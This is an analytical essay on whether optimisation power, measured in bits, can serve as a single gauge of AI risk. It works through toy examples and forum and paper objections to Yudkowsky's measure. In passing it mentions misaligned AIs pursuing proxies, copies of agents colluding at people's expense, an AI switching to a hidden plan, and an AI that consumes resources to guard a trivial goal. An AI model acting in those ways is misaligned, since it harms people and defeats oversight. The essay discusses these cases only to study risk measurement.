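# Optimisation power as a measure of AI risk

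## The idea of one number for AI risk

Optimisation power is a measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes that it ranks highly and that would otherwise be unlikely. It applies to anything that pursues a goal or behaves as if it did, such as a chess program, a company or a person with a plan. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to quantify it. Some people who think about AI risk have since come to see the danger as something that grows with the amount of optimisation power.

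If optimisation power were a good measure of AI risk, a laboratory or regulator could use a single number to judge how risky a system is. A small example shows how the number works and what it leaves out.

### Eight outcomes and two agents

Suppose a town has an empty plot of land that could become a park, a school, a clinic, a library, a row of shops, an office block, a car park or a toxic waste dump. These eight possibilities make up the *outcome space*, the set of ways things could turn out. If nobody interferes, the council will draw lots, so each possibility has a 1 in 8 chance. Those chances are the *baseline*, the probability of each outcome if the system in question does not act, or acts without aiming at anything.

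The townspeople rank the outcomes in the order above, with the park first and the dump last. Such a ranking is a *preference ordering*, and it doesn't specify how much worse the dump is than the car park. For that they need a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 10 for the park, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 for the next five, 3 for the car park and −8 for the dump.

Suppose an agent wants the park, lobbies the council and gets it. The lottery had a 1 in 8 chance of producing a result that good by the agent's own ranking. Optimisation power is that improbability, usually measured in *bits*, where each bit is one halving of probability. Reaching 1 in 8 takes three halvings, so the agent exerted 3 bits. If it had got only its second choice, the chance of doing at least that well would have been 2 in 8, and it would have scored 2 bits. A 1 in 1,024 result scores 10 bits.

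A second agent lobbies just as skilfully for its first choice, the dump, and gets it. It also exerts 3 bits of optimisation power, the same as the agent that got a park, even though everyone else ranked the dump last.

The calculation is correct, but it uses only the system's own ordering, not the townspeople's. A difference between the goal a system pursues and the goal people wanted it to pursue is *misalignment*, and it can be much subtler than a preference for toxic waste. The council may want "a place residents get some good out of", find that it cannot define this precisely, and tell the agent to maximise the number of people who pass through the site each day. The head count is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for what people value. If a car park produces the highest count, the agent delivers a car park, which again takes 3 bits of optimisation but ranks seventh out of eight on the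 town's list. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper that argues for a limit on how far general-purpose AI should optimise, the objective that developers specify in most real applications is only a proxy for what they intend.

How well an agent does can also depend on what it wants. An agent with contacts in the planning office might be able to secure any of the seven other uses but not a licence for the dump. If it ranked the dump first and the car park second, it would have to settle for the car park, which scores 2 bits. A *capability function* gives, for each goal a system might have, how well the system could achieve it. A single score reduces this function to one value, which loses information unless the system is about equally good at achieving every goal it might have.

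### Why people want a single scale

People usually sort AI risks into kinds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a typical list: misuse, where humans use AI to do harm; misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted; and systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI fits into economies and political systems and can arise without any single AI behaving badly. Lists like this help explain the risks, but without a common unit, nobody can say whether a given model adds more to misuse risk than to misalignment risk.

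Optimisation power looks like a single unit for measuring AI risk. *Optimization & AI Risk*, a short forum post labelled exploratory by its writer, makes the case about as plainly as anyone has. On this account, to optimise is to "squeeze" the world into improbable states. Earning a thousand dollars takes some squeezing, a million takes more, and a quintillion would take an enormous amount. In practice, the capacity to squeeze corresponds to how much intelligence, money or power one has. In the stock example of misalignment, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI does the squeezing by converting everything within reach into paperclips. In a coup carried out with AI, a group of people does it, using the machine for their own ends, but the people affected face much the same problem.

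The post gives two reasons for thinking that a lot of optimisation is bad in general. The first is that a world somebody else has optimised hard is unlikely to be one you would have picked, and most people do not want to live in another person's dictatorship. The second is that hard optimisation for a person's own stated wishes can go wrong, as when someone asks a superintelligent genie for safety and ends up in a white room with soft walls. A footnote adds that the fault might lie with the badly stated goal instead of optimisation itself, and concludes that it is a bit of both. This point matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because if both the amount of optimisation and the goal cause the trouble, there are two quantities to track, and the unified scale has only one.

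The post also recommends a talk by Richard Ngo, who has made a more developed argument against the usual categories. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to act on its own, and what follows will look much the same as if the AI had started it. He also found that the technical work overlaps, since monitoring users resembles monitoring AIs, and looking for an AI that might abruptly switch to a hidden plan resembles looking for a planted backdoor. He replaced the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations count, and for most purposes it does not matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

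Ngo's talk gives a reason to put people, firms and machines in the same class, which is half of the case for one number. But he did not propose to rank them by strength, and one of his examples suggests why that would not be enough. Openly released AI models look dangerous if terrorists are the ones likely to build bioweapons, but the same release might help if states are, because the states will have the AI anyway and everyone else could use it for defence. The right response depends on who holds the power, which a score in bits does not show.

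Firms, at least, fit easily on a scale of optimisation power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, compares an AI that exploits loopholes in its objective with a corporation whose reward is profit. Society wants the firm to make money within the law, and the firm hires a large team of lawyers to minimise the tax it legally owes. On this view, the firm and the AI both optimise hard for a proxy for what people want.

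Other researchers want to keep separate categories of risk. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic takeover by AI from catastrophic misuse of AI, and examines whether social measures could reduce one without increasing the other. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is less misaligned with that user, but it is also a better tool for a user planning a massacre. A change that lowers one risk and raises the other could leave the system's optimisation power unchanged.

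### The sum over goals

Ordinary risk analysis separates how likely a harmful event is from how bad it would be. For a system that pursues goals, the likelihood attaches to the goal it turns out to have, and the severity depends on what it can do in pursuit of that goal. The risk is then a sum:

*R* = Σ *p*(*g*) × *h*(*g*, *C*(*g*))

Here *p*(*g*) is the probability that the system pursues goal *g*, *C*(*g*) is the capability function's value for that goal, and *h* is the harm caused by a system of that capability pursuing that goal. The formula multiplies the probability by the harm for each possible goal and adds the results.

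In the example of the town's plot, the lottery has an average utility of 5, so any shortfall below 5 counts as harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the council's agent aims for the park, a 9% chance that it aims for the car park and a 1% chance that it aims for the dump, and that it always succeeds. The park does no harm, the car park falls short by 2 and the dump by 13. The risk is 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 13, or 0.31. If the chance that it aims for the dump doubles to 2%, at the park's expense, the risk rises to 0.44, although the agent's optimisation power is still 3 bits.

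When would one number be enough? Suppose the agent's lobbying works only half the time, whatever it lobbies for, and otherwise the lottery goes ahead. Every harm in the sum halves, so the total halves as well. In this case the harm splits into a factor for how capable the agent is and a factor for how bad its goal is, and the sum becomes the first factor multiplied by a weighted average of the second. Two agents with the same mix of possible goals will then rank by capability alone. That, in general, is the condition: the size of the harm must separate from the choice of goal. (The mix of goals must also hold still while capability grows, which is a further assumption.)

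A single factor for capability cannot represent a skill whose effect on harm depends on what the agent wants. With the original odds, the agent that cannot get a licence for the dump poses a risk of 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 2, or 0.20, because it settles for the car park if it wants the dump. If it learns how to get the licence, the risk rises to 0.31. The new skill makes no difference if the agent wants the park or the car park, but it multiplies the harm by more than six if the agent wants the dump.

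The main question is how far real systems resemble the first case or the second. One argument for separation relies on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad summarises in *What power seeking theorems do not show* as the idea that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals and will therefore pursue it. If capable systems with nearly any goal would try to take resources and control from people, then the choice of goal matters less than it seems to, and the risk depends mostly on capability. Thorstad examines the mathematical theorems that researchers have offered in support of this idea, and, as his title suggests, the step from those theorems to a forecast about actual AI is open to dispute.

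Even if convergence holds, it doesn't make all goals equal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish between levels of value that an equally capable agent might leave behind. Worst-case value is what a malicious and knowledgeable agent would produce. Orthogonal value is what results from events unrelated to human preferences. Baseline value, which is normally higher than orthogonal value, is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Their example is a Minecraft city that a player with a phobia of spiders has spent a long time building. A world unrelated to the player's wishes is an arbitrary jumble of blocks with no city, and losing the city is a catastrophe. That world is still far better than a city in which every building looks like a giant spider, which is what an agent pursuing the reverse of the player's wishes would try to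 build.

In the town's example, an agent whose first choice is picked at random does no harm on average, because its average result is 5, the same as the lottery's. Real baselines are rarely so neutral, since people have been improving their surroundings for a long time. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this in the same paper with a toy grid world, where the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state in which the agent would find the world, and 3.7 from further improvement by humans. They measure a catastrophe by how much of the gap between the orthogonal and baseline values an agent wipes out.

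If years of campaigning have tilted the town's lottery in the same way, giving the park a 1 in 2 chance while the other seven uses share the rest equally, the baseline is worth about 7.1 to the town. An agent with a random first choice lowers that by about 2.1 on average. Securing the park now takes 1 bit, while securing the dump takes 3.8. This is mildly encouraging for the single number, because moving the world away from what people have already worked for gets a higher score. But securing the school, which the town would be happy with, also takes 3.8 bits.

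The number is more useful at the low end of the scale. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that catastrophe arises from extraordinary competence, not incompetence. In the paper's example, a coding agent working on the software that manages an energy grid is unlikely to do much damage by acting at random, since even getting a change accepted takes skill. So a low score may be reassuring whatever the agent's goal, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent is dangerous. The number could therefore serve as an upper limit on harm, though not as an estimate of it.

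### Three questions for any such number

Measuring optimisation power requires a baseline for what would have happened without the agent. The lottery provided one in the council example, but for a model loose on the internet, someone has to decide what the baseline is and which set of outcomes to consider. The baseline affects the result: changing the lottery's odds reduced the measurement for the park from 3 bits to 1 bit, even though the agent did nothing different.

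The question of separation is whether harm follows from optimisation power. The answer depends partly on a system's *affordances*, meaning the access, permissions and tools it has when deployed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* counts affordances as one ingredient of agency, alongside intelligence and goal-directedness, and points out that a person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still unable to act on the world. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that powerful AIs will probably be given substantial affordances, because that will be productive. Testing a model in a sealed environment may therefore miss much of what it could do outside.

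Optimisation power sometimes adds up across systems. If two agents each secure their first choice on two separate plots with eight options each, they have achieved one of 64 possible combinations, so 3 bits plus 3 bits makes 6. If both aim for a park on the same plot, they exert 3 bits between them, and a hundred more agents helping them would not raise the figure. If one aims for a park and the other for a dump, the winner scores 3 and the loser, left with its last choice, scores 0. Bengio and his co-authors note that some companies envisage billions of deployed agents, and that agents may collude at people's expense without being programmed to, because colluding helps each achieve its goals. Copies of one system are especially likely to collude, since they may share the same goals. To calculate the combined optimisation power of many agents, one would have to know which agents were helping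 each other.

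## Yudkowsky's count of bits

Yudkowsky set out the measure in *Optimization* in September 2008 and returned to it the following month in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he added a list of qualifications. Readers' comments on the two posts include many of the objections that still matter for AI risk.

### From a ranking to a number

Yudkowsky started from the idea that good outcomes are rare. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them is a car. Even if you shuffle only the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result is a car without a working air conditioner. The Corolla's designers found one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work, and the measure expresses how small that fraction is.

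To calculate it, take the outcome *x* that the system achieved. Rank all the outcomes by the system's own preferences, and collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as *x*, including *x* itself. Add up their baseline probabilities, then take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

*OP*(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(outcomes ranked at least as high as *x*)

An agent that gets its second choice for the town's plot scores 2 bits because minus the logarithm of 2/8 is 2. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounds to 20. The logarithm keeps the figures manageable, since a one-in-a-trillion result scores only about 40 bits. He thought most real optimisation went far beyond 40 bits. For example, you would need many more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

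In the simplest version, you count outcomes as if all were equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several proposals, recommends using a default probability distribution throughout, so that 2 bits always means a 1 in 4 chance of doing this well by default.

The score from a single run can mislead because it partly reflects luck. The council's lottery for the town's plot picks at random, yet it would average about 1.1 bits against any ranking fixed in advance, because some draws land near the top. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a related example of a puzzle-solving machine that reaches the second-best of eight states twice and the best state once. Its three runs score 2, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 7/3. But over the long run the same machine might reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, and the three runs would then badly understate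 its expected score. The commenter suggested calling the score for a particular occasion "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the expected score. The expected score is more useful for assessing risk, but a single incident provides only one sample for estimating it.

The calculation also needs the system's preference ordering, which an outsider usually has to guess. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so it would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that string. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky credits a system with a goal only if stating the goal, and how strong the system is, lets you describe your observations more briefly than you otherwise could. The coin flips fail this test because stating the supposed goal takes as long as stating the string.

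The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Optimization* that people could explain any behaviour as optimising something unless they had a narrow enough prior over possible preferences. Yudkowsky replied that most things we find it useful to call optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them. That seems right for people and animals, but it is a less safe assumption for an AI that might switch to a hidden plan, since everything observed before the switch would support the wrong preference ordering.

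### Why the number is not a measure of intelligence

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and both qualifiers distinguish it from a number of bits. A summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the post in which he argued for this definition, accounts for efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources the system needed, or by the amount of optimisation that went into making it. By this standard evolution is stupid, because although it produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, it needed a global ecosystem and an enormous amount of time.

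The other qualifier concerns the range of domains in which an optimiser can work. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was the stronger optimiser at chess but could do nothing else. Yudkowsky remarked that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. The kick would have taken very little optimisation compared with a game of grandmaster chess, yet Deep Blue could not have modelled or resisted it.

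Hanson thought that dividing by resources was too crude. He preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task varies with each input, and he doubted that anyone could easily say which inputs counted as the system's intelligence. His objection applies to the definition of intelligence, not to the count of bits.

Another commenter, Nominull, objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, and that if he can still shape the world as he wishes without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

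Power is arguably the better thing to measure in an argument about danger. Yudkowsky imagined somebody insisting that an AI is mechanical and "not really intelligent" while it breaks into the internet, builds molecular machinery and kills everyone, an outcome the label would not change. He also made the converse claim that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future towards what it ranks highly could neither help nor harm humanity much.

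### The coin, the password and the song

An example from a commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* poses a problem for that converse claim. An AI's only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads the next time it is flipped. The AI vaporises the coin. Then, in case it has been tricked and the coin still exists, it builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power its continuing checks. Under the formula, the AI has exerted slightly less than 1 bit of optimisation power, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

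A system can score low because it is incapable, like an agent too clumsy to get a code change accepted on an energy grid, or because its goal leaves no room for a higher score, like the coin AI. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the system was aiming at something improbable and fell short. A regulator who saw only "1 bit" could not tell whether it had.

Yudkowsky's earlier post contains part of an answer. He wrote that people who found superconducting cables in alien machinery in space could recognise an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. The Dyson sphere would also score very high on a ranking that puts more energy above less. Scoring the means as well as the end would reveal the coin AI's power, but someone would have to choose which means to score, and the result would be several numbers instead of one.

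The bank password example raises the opposite worry, that a high score may come from very little ability. The village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has far more optimisation power than Einstein, because he can think of actions, all beginning with logging in, that would never occur to Einstein, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. On Yudkowsky's distinction this is not a flaw, since the measure is supposed to cover wealth and access. Including access is also useful for judging AI risk, because a mediocre model with an administrator's credentials may be able to do more damage than a brilliant one without them.

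A third example compares two tasks that each require a string of ten million zeros and ones. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Success at this task scores less because many more strings qualify, even though it takes a composer or something like one, while a few lines of code can do the first task.

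Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human mind finds the short program without noticing any effort. The repeated digit would be harder than the song for a search process that tried strings at random and learned only whether each had passed. He asked the commenter to imagine a mind too dim to see the shortcut that could sing MP3s very easily.

He called the quality the commenter had in mind "impressiveness". People judge a solution by how much effort it would have taken them, so they give little credit for anything obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. They also credit a program's author only once, for writing it, however many problems the program goes on to solve. He thought this partly explained why people kept saying that AI had made no progress. Impressiveness depends on much of human psychology, so he wanted to build it from the simpler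 notion of optimisation, not the reverse.

Commenting on *Optimization*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggested giving more baseline probability to the places a searcher would look first, just as someone looking for keys starts where they are most likely to be. He also warned against confusing three things: how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win games by pressing a button, but Deep Blue itself was still optimising in each game.

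Legg replied by quoting Yudkowsky's post, which had offered the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind. He argued that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score while clearly not being a powerful mind.

Legg's argument is more convincing if the purpose is to predict what a system will be able to do next, because ten million identical digits are evidence of almost nothing about a program's prospects on any other task. Yudkowsky's version is adequate for recording what a system has done to the world, since the result is just as improbable whether or not it was difficult. A risk assessment needs both, because a regulator usually wants to know about harm that has not happened yet.

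The last of these objections concerns a mind that cannot act. Suppose a vastly intelligent AI runs on a machine with a power supply and every kind of sensor, but with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It would score zero bits because it cannot steer anything.

A comment under *Optimization* illustrated the problem with two identical computers running identical software, both locked underground on the Moon. One has enough energy nearby to work its way out and the other does not. Either the identical machines differ in optimisation power, or the energy counts as part of the optimiser, in which case it is unclear how much of the universe to include. Yudkowsky had already told the same commenter that he preferred to speak of "optimization processes" for roughly this reason, since a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science to build, as well as a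 crew of engineers.

A count of bits used to assess risk therefore describes a system together with the actions available to it. A laboratory could publish a correct figure for a model in a test environment, but that figure could become outdated once a customer gives the model access to an email account.

### Whose baseline?

All these scores depend on how likely the result would have been without the optimiser. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that this makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. If you wrote the algorithm, you know where it will end up, so the result doesn't surprise you. Someone who knew everything would find no optimisers. He compared it with defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which he thought would be a poor way to start atomic theory.

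Another commenter replied that the formula uses the probability the outcome would have if there were no optimiser. Learning that there is one, and how it works, makes the outcome less surprising but doesn't change that probability.

A third participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. The whole score comes from the owner's beliefs about the room without the robot, not from doubt about the robot. The surer the owner is that the room would have stayed untidy, the higher the robot scores.

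This answers Baker's objection that knowledge makes the score vanish, but the score still depends on somebody's beliefs. For the same work, the robot would have scored 20 bits if the owner had put the chance at one in a million, and 1 bit if he had just counted the two states, tidy and untidy.

To make the measure independent of anyone's beliefs, the same participant proposed a controlled experiment that would record what happens in a messy room with the robot, then in the same room, set up the same way, without it. This works well when the scores are low. But an event with a chance of 1 in 2,048 occurs about once in 2,048 trials, and confirming a baseline of one in a million would take millions of trials without the robot. Beyond a dozen or so bits, people will in practice rely on a model of what would have happened. Nobody can run the comparison for an event that happens only once, such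 as the release of a powerful AI into a particular economy.

Another critic in the thread imagined two buttons, one that produces the world the agent most prefers and one that produces a taco. Counting states gives the first button a vastly higher score, though both are equally easy to press. A better baseline would take the surroundings into account, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But the critic thought that finding the right baseline was then the entire problem, because the baseline already had to include what is easy and what is hard.

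Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, identified a difficulty that arises even earlier. His *Meaning and Agency* (2023) takes up Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, one might imagine the car turning at random at each junction. But Yudkowsky expects the friend to get there by whatever route, so he has to set aside his belief that the driver is a competent agent while keeping everything else he believes about the city and the car.

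Demski doubts that anyone could write down a general procedure for this without some kind of agent detector, because you have to draw a boundary around the agent before you can leave it out. He therefore regards the measure as a check to run after you have found an agent, not as a way of finding one. *Embedded Agency*, an earlier paper by Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019), explains why the boundary is hard to draw. It surveys the problems that arise because real agents are physical parts of the world they act on, whereas traditional theories of rational action treat the agent as if it stood outside.

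One response to Demski was that people do this subtraction all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, you imagine a typical person in her place and compare the two. Demski agreed that people can do this but remained sceptical that there is a satisfying mathematical version.

The score also depends heavily on what is assumed to happen without the optimiser. Suppose the route to the airport has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads there. Random turning succeeds once in 59,049 tries, so measured against it the friend scores almost 16 bits. If the baseline is instead a typical local driver who would arrive nine times out of ten, the friend scores 0.15 bits. For an AI model, the baseline might be a world without the model or a world in which a competitor's model does the job. Under the first baseline, the model gets credit for everything it does, and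 under the second, only for what it does better than the competitor's model.

Yudkowsky wrote in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody will be able to calculate the number of bits exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal to approximate, like perfect Bayesian reasoning. That is reasonable for a guide to thought, but not enough for a regulator who wants to set a legal limit in bits.

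### Bottle caps and tigers

Even with a baseline that everyone accepts, a system can score highly without pursuing a goal. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives the example of a bottle cap, which makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle. If outcomes are ranked by how much water remains, and the uncapped bottle is the baseline, the cap scores a fair number of bits. A person's liver would similarly score well at maintaining their income, which would fall sharply without it.

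Yudkowsky's rule about descriptions excludes the cap, since "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler account of it than "a thing that wants the water to stay in". Filan was uneasy with that way out. Plenty of systems that ought to count as optimisers are also easy to predict from their source code, and the rule would seem to exclude them as well. In a later review of his post he put the underlying view more directly: whether something is an agent is a mechanical fact about how it works inside. (He credits Demski with somewhere between half and all of the bottle-cap example.)

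*Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, accepts the awkward conclusion that very simple systems which settle into a fixed state are optimisers. It reserves the word "agents" for the more interesting optimisers.

In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition treats the system as a whole, so it doesn't require separating the agent from its surroundings or imagining the world without the agent. A capped bottle does poorly by this standard, because if somebody takes off the cap and pours out the water, nothing brings the water back. In the discussion of Filan's post, a reader contrasted this with a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which humans would struggle to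 remove at all.

In his 2008 reply to Legg, Yudkowsky similarly described an optimiser as a process that reaches the same narrow set of outcomes from many different starting points. He later compared an asteroid with a tiger. An asteroid heading for Earth could kill a great many people, but with enough warning a can of black paint could deflect it, and it wouldn't correct its course afterwards. A tiger follows you when you dodge and waits under the tree if you climb one. It fails only when you try something outside its experience, such as poisoned meat.

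This describes the coin AI's power better than the count of bits does. The AI's target covers half the possibilities, so hitting it counts for only 1 bit. But the AI would use its Dyson sphere to keep the coin from landing heads despite almost any interference. People who wanted to stop it would care far more about this robustness than about the 1 bit.

Demski noted that Flint's definition suits continuing goals, such as being president, better than goals with a date, such as becoming president in 2030, because it needs a system whose dynamics stay stable over time. He was also suspicious of its reliance on disturbances that may never occur. Robustness, like the number of bits, describes how well a system achieves its target but not how it affects everything else.

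### What the ranking leaves out

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagined a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. You force it into the safe position. The laws of thermodynamics require the disorder you removed to go somewhere, so you release a photon of waste heat into space. You have exerted 1 bit of optimisation power to save the world, and the photon doesn't matter because you don't care about photons. On his account, all optimisation brings order to the things the optimiser cares about and pushes disorder into everything else.

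Yudkowsky presented this as a fact about life in general. It is comforting in the case of human beings, because the waste is mostly heat. But if a powerful AI had a different ranking, that ranking might leave out the atmosphere or people.

Suppose the agent that wants a park on the town's plot gets it by burning down the town hall along with every rival application. Without the agent, the hall had a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, whatever the lottery's result. Splitting each of the eight outcomes in two, with the hall standing or burnt, doesn't capture the damage, because the agent doesn't care about the hall and ranks a park equally in either case. Together, the two park outcomes had a 1 in 8 chance, so the agent still scores 3 bits, the same as if it had got the park by lobbying.

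The townspeople would rank any outcome with a burnt hall below every outcome with the hall standing. By their ranking the result scores almost zero, because almost anything the lottery produced would have been at least as good. For the fire to register in the score, they have to reverse their ranking and calculate the chance of an outcome at least this bad, which was 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits. They could not have got this figure from information about what the agent wanted, however much of it they had.

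## The search for a better measure and an impossibility result

Yudkowsky's count of bits ignores the size of the gaps in utility between outcomes, such as the 11 points between the town's car park and its dump. In 2023 Matt MacDermott and a co-author looked for a measure that would account for these gaps. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, which turned a vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked whether optimisation might have a similar universal scale.

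Their first attempt slightly changed Yudkowsky's formula, replacing the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least as good as the result with the share of baseline expected utility from those outcomes. They measured each utility upwards from the worst outcome on the list. For the town's plot, these utilities add up to 104 and the park accounts for 18, so securing the park scores 2.5 bits instead of 3.

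The worst outcome on the list doesn't have to be possible. If somebody adds a meteor strike worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening, the park's score rises to 3.0 bits although nothing in the town has changed. MacDermott and his co-author thought the score would fall towards zero in such a case, but their formula returns it to the ordinary count of bits. They wanted a measure less sensitive to such additions.

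### Six requirements

They then approached the problem from the other end and wrote down what a good measure would have to do. It would take in the baseline probabilities, the probabilities that result from the agent's action, and a utility function, and it would return one number. They set six formal requirements:

1. Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a tiny change in the score.
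2. Scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Shifting: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score alone.
4. Zero for no gain: an action that leaves expected utility where the baseline had it scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: if one action yields higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
6. Linearity: if an action is a gamble between two others, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the odds.

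Scaling and shifting matter because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. The town could multiply all its utilities by ten, or add a hundred to each, and still make the same choices. Alex Altair, a researcher who had worked on the problem since 2012, suggested dividing the gain in expected utility by the size of expected utility. This proposal fails because shifting the utilities changes the score. Securing the park lifts the town from 5 to 10, which scores 5/5, or 1. With a hundred added to every utility, securing the same park scores 5/105, or about 0.05.

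Linearity keeps the analogy with Shannon's information theory, in which the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. A linear measure of optimisation is likewise an average of scores for separate outcomes. An informal seventh requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should reveal something that expected utility does not, as information theory reveals things that probability alone does not.

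The 2008 measure meets scaling, shifting and linearity but fails the other three. It breaks continuity when two outcomes tie. If the townspeople slowly warm to the clinic, their third choice, until they like it as much as the school, the score for securing the school stays at 2 bits until the tie and then drops to 1.4. The measure also breaks the rule about zero, because the council's lottery averages 1.1 bits even though it gains nothing over itself.

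The failure of monotonicity matters most for risk. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. An agent that gets the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3. The baseline had a 2 in 3 chance of doing at least that well, so the agent scores 0.58 bits. A second agent takes an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes, which score 0 and 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79. It scores higher than the first agent, even though its expected utility is only 2, less than the 2.33 it would have expected from not acting.

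The same thing happens with the town's plot. An agent that gambles evenly between the park and the dump scores 1.5 bits on the town's own ranking, and an agent that reliably delivers the clinic scores 1.4. But the gamble's expected utility is 1 and the clinic's is 8. A ranking limits how much a bad result can lower the score, because the worst outcome always scores zero, however terrible it is.

### Why the six requirements leave only expected utility

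MacDermott and his co-author proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the agent's expected utility with a different unit and zero point. One such measure subtracts the baseline's expected utility and divides by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. In the town example, the park scores (10 − 5)/18, or 0.28, and the dump scores −0.72. Although this measure meets the requirements, it adds no information beyond the utilities themselves.

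The proof is short and relies heavily on linearity. Linearity means that each outcome has its own score and that an action's score is a weighted average of these. The measure therefore assigns one number to each outcome, which is the form of a utility function.

Monotonicity then fixes the spacing in the table. In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst has an expected utility of 3, the same as the middle outcome. A gamble with a slightly higher chance of the best outcome must score above the middle outcome, and one with a slightly lower chance must score below it. The middle score must therefore lie exactly three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest, as the middle utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, in general, two tables that rank every gamble in the same way can differ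 only in their unit and zero.

The rule about zero sets the zero point by requiring the scores to average to zero under the baseline. The three scores are therefore −7/3, 2/3 and 5/3, times a positive unit that the rules leave open. Scaling and shifting ensure that the table does not depend on how the preferences are written down, and continuity prevents it from changing abruptly.

That leaves a small gap. The unit could depend in some subtle way on the baseline and the utilities, and a clever choice might still turn out to be useful, so MacDermott and his co-author called their result "moderately strong evidence" against an interesting measure of this kind. (The agent also has to care about something. If its utilities shrink towards complete indifference, scaling holds the score fixed all the way down, the rule about zero then makes it nothing, and continuity forbids the jump.)

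A number that met all six requirements would measure how much an agent had gained by its own standards. This is discouraging for AI risk, because the number would not measure how hard the gain was to achieve, which the bits were supposed to measure, or how much it harmed anyone else.

### Which requirement to drop

One reader doubted that a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. Suppose you want to maximise your income, and a menial job would pay more than robbing somebody at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under monotonicity, the robbery counts as less optimisation, although it is harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, and that someone who robs a bank for little money and no enjoyment has not done anything very impressive. That is a reasonable view of the robber's skill, but it leaves out the harm to the bank.

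Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, suggested dropping linearity instead. His idea starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, whatever anyone wants. MacDermott and his co-author used KL divergence for this, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, averaged over outcomes. The score of an action is then the least disturbance that would have done as well:

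*OP* = min *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), over every *q* with at least the action's expected utility

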